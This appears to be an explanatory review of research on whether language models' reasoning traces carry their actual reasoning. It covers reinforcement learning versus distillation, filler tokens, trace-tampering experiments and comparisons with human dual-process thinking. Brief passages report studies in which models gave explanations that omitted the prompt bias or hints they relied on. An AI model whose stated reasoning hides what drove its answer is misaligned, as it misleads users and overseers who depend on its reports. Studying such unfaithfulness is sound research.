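The researchers sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking an intermediate result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal state that made the base model more likely to produce that kind of step. Then they ran the two models side by side. When both predicted the same next token, the combined system wrote it. When they disagreed, the researchers used the reasoning model's internal state to identify which kind of step was due, then shifted the base model's internal state in the matching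 direction and let the base model produce the token.

In four pairs of base and reasoning models where the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning alone, steering the base model on only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens recovered about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap on three mathematics benchmarks. The largest base model in this group, with 32 billion weights, rose from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent on GSM8K, against 97.2 for the reasoning model. On the harder MATH500 it rose from 61.1 to 81.8, against 95.8. Steering in random directions made the base model perform worse than no steering, and choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery to between 20 and 28 per cent.

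In four pairs where the reasoning model was trained by distillation, the same method recovered only 11 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their method may have found poor directions for the distilled models, but the difference between the two kinds of training matches what Yue and colleagues found by counting answers.

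The experiment shows less about the base model alone than the paper's title suggests. The reasoning model runs alongside the base model at every token and picks every intervention, and knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach may be a large part of solving a hard problem. The conclusion also covers only pure reinforcement learning, and commercial models often mix methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts with thousands of example traces and then alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. The experiment recovered only about 20 per cent of the gap for QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

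### Skipping the thinking block and sampling in parallel

If training makes good solutions likely, a trained model might not always need a long trace to reach one. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, using a 32-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They filled its thinking block in advance with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and the model went straight to its written solution.

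On two benchmarks of formal proofs, skipping the block made almost no difference to accuracy at any k, and the model used less than a third of the tokens. On five benchmarks of mathematics and coding, skipping it lowered accuracy at k = 1, but the gap had closed at the largest k tested (16 or 64). When both modes were capped at about 700 tokens, skipping the block was clearly more accurate on one set of competition problems, at 51.3 per cent against 28.9. The cap lowers accuracy with long traces because the harness cuts them off before the model has finished.

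Short attempts can also run in parallel. The user waits only as long as the slowest attempt takes, but a person or program must then choose an answer. For formal proofs, a program can check every attempt. Parallel sampling without the thinking block matched a single full-length response on these proofs in one-seventh of the time, with a quarter of the tokens. Where no checker existed, Ma and colleagues chose the answer by a vote that gave more weight to answers in which the model's token probabilities indicated more confidence. On a set of Olympiad mathematics problems, this method scored 55.8 per cent against 54.1 for full thinking, in one-ninth of the time.

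Voting often fails to pick the correct answer even when one of the attempts has found it. On AIME 2025, with a cap of 3,500 tokens, at least one short attempt was right on 53.7 per cent of problems, but the weighted vote chose correctly on only 33.3 per cent. This limits how useful a high pass@k is in practice. If a base model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, voting will usually pick a more common wrong answer. Voting will nearly always pick the right answer once the model solves the problem 60 per cent of the time, so training can be very useful even if it creates no new ability.

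In the "no thinking" condition, Ma and colleagues mainly removed the long search, with its false starts and checks. The model still did some reasoning in its worked solution. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can recover reasoning steps after a prompt suppresses the thinking block. *AdaptThink* (2025), a follow-up, found that restoring this search helped notably only on challenging problems. Ma and colleagues tested a distilled model, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning elicits ability or creates it.

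Parallel sampling also has a limit that the computational view predicts. Sampling sixty-four short attempts gives the model more chances to find a good approach, but the longest chain of dependent operations is still confined to a single attempt. Short attempts therefore can't replace a long trace on a task such as tracking a thousand swaps.

### Training curves, longer training and lucky answers

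DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example for the opposing view, that training adds new ability. Its results improved as its traces grew longer, although DeepSeek gave it no example traces. But both sides expect training to improve single attempts, so the improvement doesn't show what the base model could have done in hundreds of attempts. The growth in length also has an ordinary explanation. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that if long traces are right more often than short ones, the algorithm will make long traces more common.

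A better argument is that the experiments were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained models for much longer than usual and reported reasoning strategies that the base model could not reach "even under extensive sampling". Longer training may require intervention, though. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes an extended run in which coding scores suddenly collapsed. Training of this kind often penalises a model for drifting too far from a fixed reference copy, and the remedy was to replace that copy with a newer one and restart the optimiser. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* also acknowledged a loss in reasoning capacity as measured by pass@k.

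The most direct objection is to pass@k itself. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64 per cent. Base models guess better than that, so some of their successes at large k may be lucky guesses that followed bad reasoning.

Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,024 attempts give the right answer, but only two of those have sound reasoning. Pass@256 is then 99.7 per cent, and CoT-Pass@256 is 44 per cent. They compared a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model with its trained version and had another language model judge each trace several times. The base model caught up as usual under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed well ahead under the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and 2025, at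 every k up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked some traces by hand. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5 per cent of the time, 24 had at least one sound trace. On AIME 2024, five of the six hard problems they could judge also had one. These samples are small, but people did the checking, whereas Wen and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters as the judge. The two findings are compatible if base models can reason soundly on most of these problems but do so even more rarely than their correct answers suggest. In that case, lucky answers explain part of the crossing, but probably not all of it.

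### Tasks where a guess cannot succeed

Coding avoids much of this problem, since a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. The curves Yue and colleagues measured also crossed on coding tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used coding tasks that the starting model never solved. Ordinary training did not improve the model, as expected when no attempt in a group succeeds. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed, and once full solutions began to appear, they switched to rewarding only those. By the end, pass@k had risen by nearly 100 points.

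In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which a program can check every step. Their model learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another might turn "bc" into "a". The researchers trained the model from scratch on chains of single-rule steps, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. Then they gave it long strings to reduce to a single letter and based the reward only on the final result.

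In all but the easiest of five groups of problems, the single-rule solution was too long for the 256-token limit, so the model needed shortcuts. This table shows how many problems the model solved before reinforcement learning:

| Attempts | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

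After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems from the hardest groups within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a", although no such merged step appeared in its earlier training. The reinforcement learning used only problems from the first three groups. This shows that a model can get past the lack of a learning signal by learning a procedure on problems it sometimes solves and then applying it to problems it never solved.

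A simpler method, which imitates only successful attempts, improved faster at first but then levelled off. It copies everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. For example, if an invalid step appears in one of two successes and five of six failures, imitation still copies it, while group relative policy optimisation makes it less likely.

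Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The token limit complicates the result, because with more tokens the original model might have solved some of the hard strings by applying one rule at a time. Training did clearly add a shorter way to solve them.

### The prediction that separates the two sides

Both sides expect training to raise pass@1. They disagree about problems that the base model never solves, even with a large number of attempts. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out, some of these problems should become solvable in the same number of attempts if training creates ability, but none should if it only elicits existing ability.

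In the evidence so far, whether training only brings out existing ability depends on the model and the task. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests measuring two things before training: whether the model ever produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out each part separately. If it can do both, training should mainly amplify existing ability. If it can do only the parts, training may teach it to combine them. If it lacks some of the parts, reinforcement learning alone will probably fail. In Qu's experiments on three small models, mastering every part was not enough. Some models improved only after a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the parts, which led them to produce a few complete solutions that reinforcement learning could reward.

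*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports the same dependence. The curves before and after reinforcement learning stayed apart up to k = 512 when the model had learned only the separate skills, but the model from before reinforcement learning caught up by k = 32 when it had already practised the combined task.

Outside artificial tasks, the gains at large k are smaller. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested tool-using models on 300 problems. Training raised the number solvable over many attempts from 243 to 251. All the net gain came from questions outside mathematics, which the training had left out. On the mathematics questions, the trained model gained three problems and lost three.

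Finite sampling also cannot rule out a low success rate that training could amplify. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still have a true success rate of 0.3 per cent. The string-rewriting experiment gives a tighter limit, because all 1,024 attempts failed on each of 32 problems, which puts the average rate below about 0.01 per cent.

The evidence is also limited by model size. Wen and colleagues noted in 2025 that most studies used models of up to 32 billion weights because reinforcement learning is expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the base models behind their reasoning models, so outside researchers can't compare the two.

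## The view that the steps need not mean what they say

Both views so far assume that a model uses what its trace contains. In the seat problem, for example, the pass that writes 349 would read 408 from the line above and subtract 59. A third view is that a trace can raise accuracy even if its sentences are not the reasoning that produced the answer.

A model in thinking mode draws its answer from P(a | x, τ), so any change to the trace τ can shift the answer's probabilities, but the shift need not follow from the logic of the steps. The model might determine its answer while processing the question, then write steps that lead to it. It might use the trace's tokens for extra computation, regardless of what the words mean. Or the trace might resemble text that preceded right answers in training, which could make a right answer more likely, as a well-chosen prompt does.

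### The argument against calling them thoughts

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has argued for this view at length. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object even to the words "reasoning" and "thinking", and use "intermediate tokens" instead.

They argue in part that reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used doesn't guarantee valid steps, because it doesn't grade them. Sound steps could still become more common if they lead to right answers more often, and the stricter pass@k results of Wen and colleagues suggest that they do.

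They also argue that human-sounding text proves little, because models learn from huge amounts of human writing. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha" that its model wrote partway through a solution. The word marks a sudden change of mind in a person, but a model's next forward pass differs from the previous one only by a single extra token of input. This is a good reason not to treat the word as evidence of insight. It doesn't show that the token has no effect, since written tokens carry results back to the network's first layer.

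Traces that help a model can also be hard for people to follow. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the best material for training a smaller model, but readers rated them the least interpretable. They also note that accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained R1-Zero to write more readable traces.

They accept that a trace may contain passages a person could read as reasoning, but say that this may be accidental and that users can't rely on it. They exclude tool calls from their claim because these have effects outside the model, and they do not object to research into how the tokens help the model itself.

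Their own explanation, which they call speculative, is that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, some added text PA makes success more likely:

P(success | T + PA) > P(success | T)

A reasoning model would then have learned to write a suitable PA for each task. PA could be gibberish or a correct derivation, since either could make the right answer more likely. The inequality is consistent with both possibilities, so only experiments can distinguish between them.

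### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They solved each training maze with A*, a standard search algorithm, and turned its run into a trace listing every square it added to its search and every square it finished with. A program can replay such a trace and reject it at the first illegal step, such as a move into a wall. Nobody can check this strictly the pages of ordinary English that DeepSeek-R1 writes.

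The researchers compared three training sets built from the same 500,000 mazes. The first contained only mazes and routes. The second added the correct A* trace before each route. The third shuffled those traces, so that each maze had another maze's trace before its own correct route. The table shows how often each model found a legal route in 1,000 new mazes of each kind.

| Training data | Same kind of maze | Kruskal mazes | Depth-first mazes | Cave-like mazes |
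|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

Training on traces for the wrong maze helped about as much as training on correct ones. On a second training set, of mazes with randomly placed walls, it helped far more. The model trained on wrong-maze traces solved 89.1 per cent of new mazes of that kind, against 56.2 per cent for the model trained on correct traces.

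Even for the model with correct traces, 19 per cent of successes on that kind of maze in the second set followed an invalid trace. For a separate model trained on 50,000 mazes, this share rose as the mazes got harder, reaching about half in the hardest group.

Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy but did not make the traces more valid. The swapped model from the first set reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on familiar mazes but still produced no valid traces. In the second set, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while its share of valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

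Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed correct and swapped traces in different proportions. Accuracy fell when they swapped a few traces, then recovered as swapped traces became the majority. They infer that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one.

This is strong evidence that a trace can help a great deal without being about the problem. It doesn't show where the gain comes from. The extra tokens may give the network more positions to compute over, or the model may learn more about mazes from the longer training examples. The task also allows a model to succeed with an irrelevant trace, because it writes the route one move at a time and can do some serial computation as it answers. The mazes also have a fixed size, while the theorems about written steps concern inputs that grow without limit.

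The results extend beyond mazes to some degree. Valmeekam and colleagues found a largely similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model. In a question-answering study that Kambhampati and colleagues report, Llama and Qwen models learned more from incorrect traces paired with right answers than from correct traces. Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics and coding traces full of wrong operations, and it still performed much better than it had before that training. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence, because a model can gain from the layout of a solution and still gain more from its content.

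### Four ways to tamper with a trace

Swapping traces in training changes what a model learns. Researchers test whether an already trained model uses its trace by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. The seat problem shows what each kind of alteration can reveal.

| Change | In the seat problem | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Stop after 17 × 4 = 68 | The model needed the missing lines |
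| Insert an error | Write 418 in place of 408 and stop there | If the answer is 359, the model used the written number |
| Paraphrase it | Put the same sums into words | The exact wording mattered as well as the meaning |
| Replace it with filler | Write dots in place of the four lines | The model needed the content, and extra positions were not enough |

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the trace, or it may have corrected the error. It may also be able to answer from the question alone, so the experimenter has to test it without a trace too.

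Early studies gave mixed evidence on whether models use the reasoning they write. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which the correct option in every worked example was (A). The models' answers shifted towards (A), but the models gave other reasons in their explanations. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that cutting or corrupting a reasoning trace could lower accuracy, so the models used at least some of the text. Replacing the trace with dots gave no benefit. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only after special training on problems that split into parallel parts.

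Newer reasoning models still leave influences out of their traces. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in the prompt. Models that relied on a hint often mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time, though the rate was much higher in some settings. Such an omission shows that a trace is incomplete, but the steps the model did write may still have contributed to the answer.

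### When the answer line outweighs the steps

Inserted errors can mislead the experimenter because the model may just copy an altered answer. Solutions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24," and an error near the end often changes that line.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this by putting complete solutions in the prompt of a small open model, Qwen 2.5-3B. The model answered 97 per cent of the problems correctly. Errors in the first or middle third of the solution made no difference, while errors in the last third cut accuracy to 21 per cent. Most of that drop depended on the line stating the answer rather than on the final reasoning steps. When Garcia removed that line and kept all the reasoning, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96 to 92 per cent.

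A second experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5-3B gave the right answer.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line has the larger effect, but the steps matter too. Correct steps still led to the right answer in 38 per cent of problems where the answer line was wrong.

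The effect mostly disappears in larger models. When correct steps ended with a line stating a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-7B gave that answer every time. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, gave it 30 per cent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B only 1 per cent.

Garcia's result weakens older evidence on both sides. A large drop in accuracy may mean only that the model copied a damaged answer, and an intact answer line may explain why accuracy fell only slightly after an early error. However, the experiment tested how a model reads a finished solution. When Garcia examined models as they wrote their own traces, fewer than 5 per cent had committed to the final answer early.

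Removing the line can also cause problems. When one version replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B put the wrong sign on 94 of 100 answers. Garcia therefore recommends testing the model without a solution, recording where the answer appears, and corrupting each part of the solution in turn.

### Counting before answering

Dots did not help the commercial models of 2023, but similar filler helps several recent ones. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45 to 51 per cent on fairly easy competition problems that it had to answer without written steps. Repeating the problem also helped. In separate tests, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18 to 34 per cent on questions that require a model to chain three facts together.

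Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, ran a broader test on 13 models. They switched reasoning off and gave each model ten worked examples in the prompt, with the numbers from 1 to 100 between question and answer. They compared this with the same prompt without the numbers. This filler was identical for every question, so it contained no information about any of them. One task was to evaluate five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and the other was to multiply two four-digit numbers.

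| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of these problems without filler or written steps, so newer models may not need a trace for tasks that once called for one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most from filler, rising from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent on arithmetic, but its programming interface, like those of both GPT models, doesn't let an experimenter write the start of the response. Baherwani and colleagues warn that their results may therefore depend on which responses entered the comparison.

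Extra computation doesn't explain every effect of filler. Qwen3-235B, which gained nothing from counting, responded differently to each of 17 kinds of filler. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered its multiplication score when the prompt had no examples and raised it when the prompt had ten. On Qwen3.5-397B, lists of fruits or animals cut multiplication accuracy from 90.6 per cent to almost zero, because the model wrote long responses instead of using the short answer format.

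In one test on Qwen3-235B, researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. The filler still improved performance on multiplication when the prompt contained no examples. The model couldn't have been using those positions to work on the problem, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing where the model attended.

### What the filler positions compute

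In other cases, models do work on the problem at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues studied the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose internal states they could inspect. One task was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and another was to find a value that took several steps to derive from a short system of equations.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
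| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Letter in a name found through another fact | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains, while scrambled sequences gave smaller ones. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model used filler to process the question.

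The researchers then applied the network's final scoring step to the internal states in its lower layers to find the highest-scoring token for each state. For tungsten and carbon, the first atomic number appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the top layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

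To test whether the answer depended on these states, they took 500 pairs of problems in which the model had to add the same number to different facts. They copied the stored states at the filler positions from the first problem in each pair into the second. On the second problem, the first problem's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. The filler positions therefore held information that the model used, though usually not enough to decide the answer.

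In the same measurements, the intermediate values in the equations appeared in the same order with dots as with no filler, from lower layers to higher ones. When the model wrote out a solution, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. Dots seem to spread one pass's calculation over more positions. They can't carry a new result back to the first layer, because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed.

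This fits the computational view, according to which filler can help with a few facts or equations but shouldn't help with a thousand swaps that each depend on the one before.

### Asking for reasons after the answer

Part of the gain from "think step by step" may come from the instruction itself. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) separated the effect of the instruction from that of the steps by asking models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. Because the justification comes after the answer, only the request for it can affect the answer.

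The request raised accuracy in 99 of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. On AMC 8, a mathematics contest for younger pupils, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 19.8 to 28.7 per cent. On a set of logic and language puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 60.9 to 70.6 per cent. On GSM8K, most changes were within about 1.5 percentage points, and several were negative.

As a control, the researchers asked for a summary or a statement of confidence instead of a justification. Asking for a justification gave the best results, but only by 0.7 to 3.3 points on the three benchmarks they compared. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model already prepares for the justification while it computes the answer. Since the margins are small, it may simply be that almost any request for a more careful response helps a little.

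The method also leaves hard problems mostly unsolved. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best result with a prompt alone, scoring 16.8 per cent on problems from the February Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The researchers acknowledge that such problems may still need steps before the answer.

### How far ahead the answer forms

If the written steps only justify an answer the model has already reached, its internal states should contain that answer early in the trace. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for it with probes, small models used to predict later parts of a response from the internal state at a given point.

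On tasks where the answer depends on a series of smaller results, the probes could predict the answer reliably only near the end of the trace, after the model had done the relevant steps. They could predict the next few tokens, but their accuracy fell quickly with distance, and they couldn't reliably predict the length of the trace. This is evidence against the idea that the model already has a finished solution and only writes it up in the trace.

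The probes did find a rough early signal of the answer on some tasks. It was weaker than the answer the model gave directly without a trace, and Xu and colleagues attribute it to pattern matching. They could still use it to identify when a trace was unnecessary, which let them skip the trace on 16.2 per cent of a set of common-sense questions and 12.4 per cent of a broad set of exam questions, with almost no loss of accuracy.

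By contrast, *Reasoning Theater* (2026), as Baherwani and colleagues describe it, shows that a final answer can be recovered from a model's internal states well before a reader could find it in the trace. The two findings are compatible if a model can often recall or guess the answer to a factual question at once but has to work through a long calculation. The trace can then contribute little to the factual answer and still be necessary for the calculation.

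### Where the content carries the result

The main reply to Kambhampati and colleagues is that the content of the steps matters when a problem is too hard to solve in one pass. Garcia tested this with 60 artificial problems whose solutions established key quantities early and didn't restate the answer at the end, where the model could have copied it. The small open model Phi-3-mini solved 23.3 per cent of them from the question alone and 80 per cent with the steps. Errors in the early steps cut its accuracy to 3.3 per cent. The model evidently used the false values, since it would have done better by ignoring the steps. Errors in the last third lowered accuracy only to 70 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

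Li and colleagues' "hint" models couldn't read back their intermediate results and did poorly on serial tasks, which also suggests that the content of written steps can matter. *Reading Between the Dots* cites a study in which a 1.5-billion-weight model, fine-tuned on artificial tasks, relied on the intermediate values it had written.

Filler also tends to add less than written steps do. It added 6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition problems and 10 to 11 on arithmetic and multiplication. DeepSeek V3 gained an unusually large 30 points on equations but still got 39 per cent of the problems wrong. By comparison, the steps in Garcia's artificial problems added 57 points, and GPT-5.2 went from chance to nearly perfect on Tomlinson and colleagues' larger serial problems when they turned reasoning on. These figures come from different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but Baherwani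 and colleagues also describe the gain from filler as small beside the gain from written steps on the same problems. Reinforcement learning hasn't closed the gap. When Baherwani and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-235B with filler in place of a trace, the model developed strong preferences among the kinds of filler but gained no lasting advantage from using it.

The maze results remain the best evidence that the content of the steps can be unnecessary. A sharper test would train models to track five objects through long lists of swaps, using reasoning traces taken from other problems. The answer is only five letters long, so a model can do little serial computation while writing it, and an irrelevant trace can't carry intermediate results forward. If the computational view is right, models trained this way should fail once the lists are long enough.

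## The view that fast and slow modes resemble human deliberation

The three views so far explain a trace by what happens in the network or in its training. A fourth uses terms from psychology. People answer some questions at once and have to work others out, and a hybrid model's two settings seem to resemble these two ways of answering. If the resemblance is more than superficial, decades of research on human judgement could help predict when thinking mode will improve an answer. One might also expect a model in thinking mode to set better priorities and keep to its goals, as careful people are supposed to.

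### Dual-process theory

According to dual-process theory, human thought involves two kinds of process. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed an early version in 1975, using a puzzle called the selection task. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 4 on the other". The right choice is A and 7, because only an A without a 4 breaks the rule. Most people choose A and 4, the cards the rule mentions.

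If the rule says that there is *not* a 4 behind an A, the same habit produces the right answer. Wason and Evans asked participants to explain their choices, and found that people gave sound logical reasons when the habit worked and poor ones when it didn't. They suggested that one process had picked the cards and another had supplied the justification. Dual-process theory began with a result much like the ones that make researchers doubt reasoning traces.

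Evans and Keith Stanovich gave a stricter definition in 2013. Type 1 processes run automatically once something triggers them. Type 2 processes need working memory, which holds a small amount of information in mind during a task. They let people reason about imagined situations without confusing them with the real one. Speed, effort and bias often correlate with one type or the other, but they aren't part of the definition.

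Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), calling the two modes System 1 and System 2. In his account, System 1 constantly suggests answers, and System 2 usually accepts them but can step in when an answer is missing or looks wrong. He also assigned attention and self-control to System 2. He presented the two systems as useful fictions and didn't claim they were separate parts of the brain.

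### Two ways to map the theory onto models

Most AI researchers who use dual-process theory match direct mode with System 1 and thinking mode with System 2. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, write that models with reasoning off "resemble System 1 in that they favour fast and less deliberative responses". They limit the comparison to observable behaviour. *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking*, which concerns systems that interpret images, bases the comparison on computation instead, describing System II thinking as "analogous to the ability to consume computational resources" to improve performance.

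Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a self-published guide for engineers, applies the theory to models differently. He calls GPT-4, Claude and Llama "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token after another, and he reserves "System 1" for models that output a decision in one or a few passes, such as spam filters. A chatbot in direct mode is therefore System 1 on the usual mapping and System 2 on Roitman's. Both mappings are based on real features of the models, but the theory has no rule for deciding which feature matters most for a machine.

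### Trick questions

Trick questions provided the first good evidence for the usual mapping between models' fast and slow modes and human thinking. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people immediately say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

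In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave OpenAI's models new versions of such problems, along with questions that contain a false assumption. Larger models gave the tempting wrong answer more often than smaller ones, but ChatGPT broke this trend, usually writing out the steps and getting the answer right. The researchers compared the written steps to a notepad that a person uses to support System 2.

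They also told ChatGPT to answer without steps, and it remained fairly accurate. This complicates the result, because the newer models' direct answers had improved too. A failure in direct mode in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of how models perform in that mode now.

In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a task that depended less on a trick. People and models first gathered evidence and then used it to decide, and the researchers compared their behavior at each stage with near-optimal strategies. Extended reasoning was the main factor in strong performance and greatly improved the models' inferences from the evidence.

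### Trace length and human solving time

If thinking mode resembles deliberation, the problems that take people longest should also produce the longest reasoning traces. Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed volunteers on seven kinds of problem and gave the same problems to reasoning models, counting the tokens the models wrote because running time depends on hardware. Both people and models spent the least effort on arithmetic and the most on puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids.

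*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between trace length and human time was 0.57 within a kind of problem and 0.97 across kinds. A correlation of 0.57 means one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The 0.97 correlation is more striking, but it is based on only seven averages.

Part of the match between models' token counts and human response times could come from question length, because longer questions take people more time to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examined problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Question length alone correlated at 0.67 with human response time. After the researchers controlled for length, the token counts of one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, still correlated with human times.

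In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that a match between the number of tokens a model writes and the time people take doesn't show that the tokens contribute to the answer. They ran the same open model on six of the original tasks, at several effort levels and with no reasoning trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. The model wrote about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as to add double-digit ones, though people took longer to add the double-digit numbers. The researchers suggest that models learn from training examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions, and reproduce that pattern.

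Hu and Wang tested the same model and a smaller one at low, medium and high effort. The correlation across six tasks was about 0.89 at every level. They also compared easier with harder arithmetic, such as sums without and with a carry. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models used more tokens on average for the harder problems, so trace length is unlikely to be just a fixed habit. However, the effort setting hardly changed trace length on arithmetic, so those tasks couldn't show much about what more effort does.

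People and models can also both need more effort on the same problems without sharing a method. A person and a computer both need longer to sort a thousand cards than ten, even if they sort them in different ways. The computational view already predicts longer useful traces for problems with more dependent steps. De Varda and colleagues themselves told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably happens in a form other than language.

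The match also reverses in comparisons of repeated attempts at the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that people spent less time on attempts they got wrong than on those they got right, while reasoning models wrote more tokens on their wrong attempts. When people fail, they have often given up or accepted their first answer, while models that fail have more often kept going.

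### The nudge experiment

Halimeh and colleagues used nudges to test a prediction that distinguishes the two systems more directly. A nudge is a change in how options appear that influences a choice without removing any option or changing its price. Some psychologists classify nudges by the system they act on. A preselected product acts on System 1, since keeping it takes no thought, while a statement about what other customers like acts on System 2, since a person has to consider it. If thinking mode resembles System 2, it should weaken the effect of preselection and strengthen the effect of the statement about other customers.

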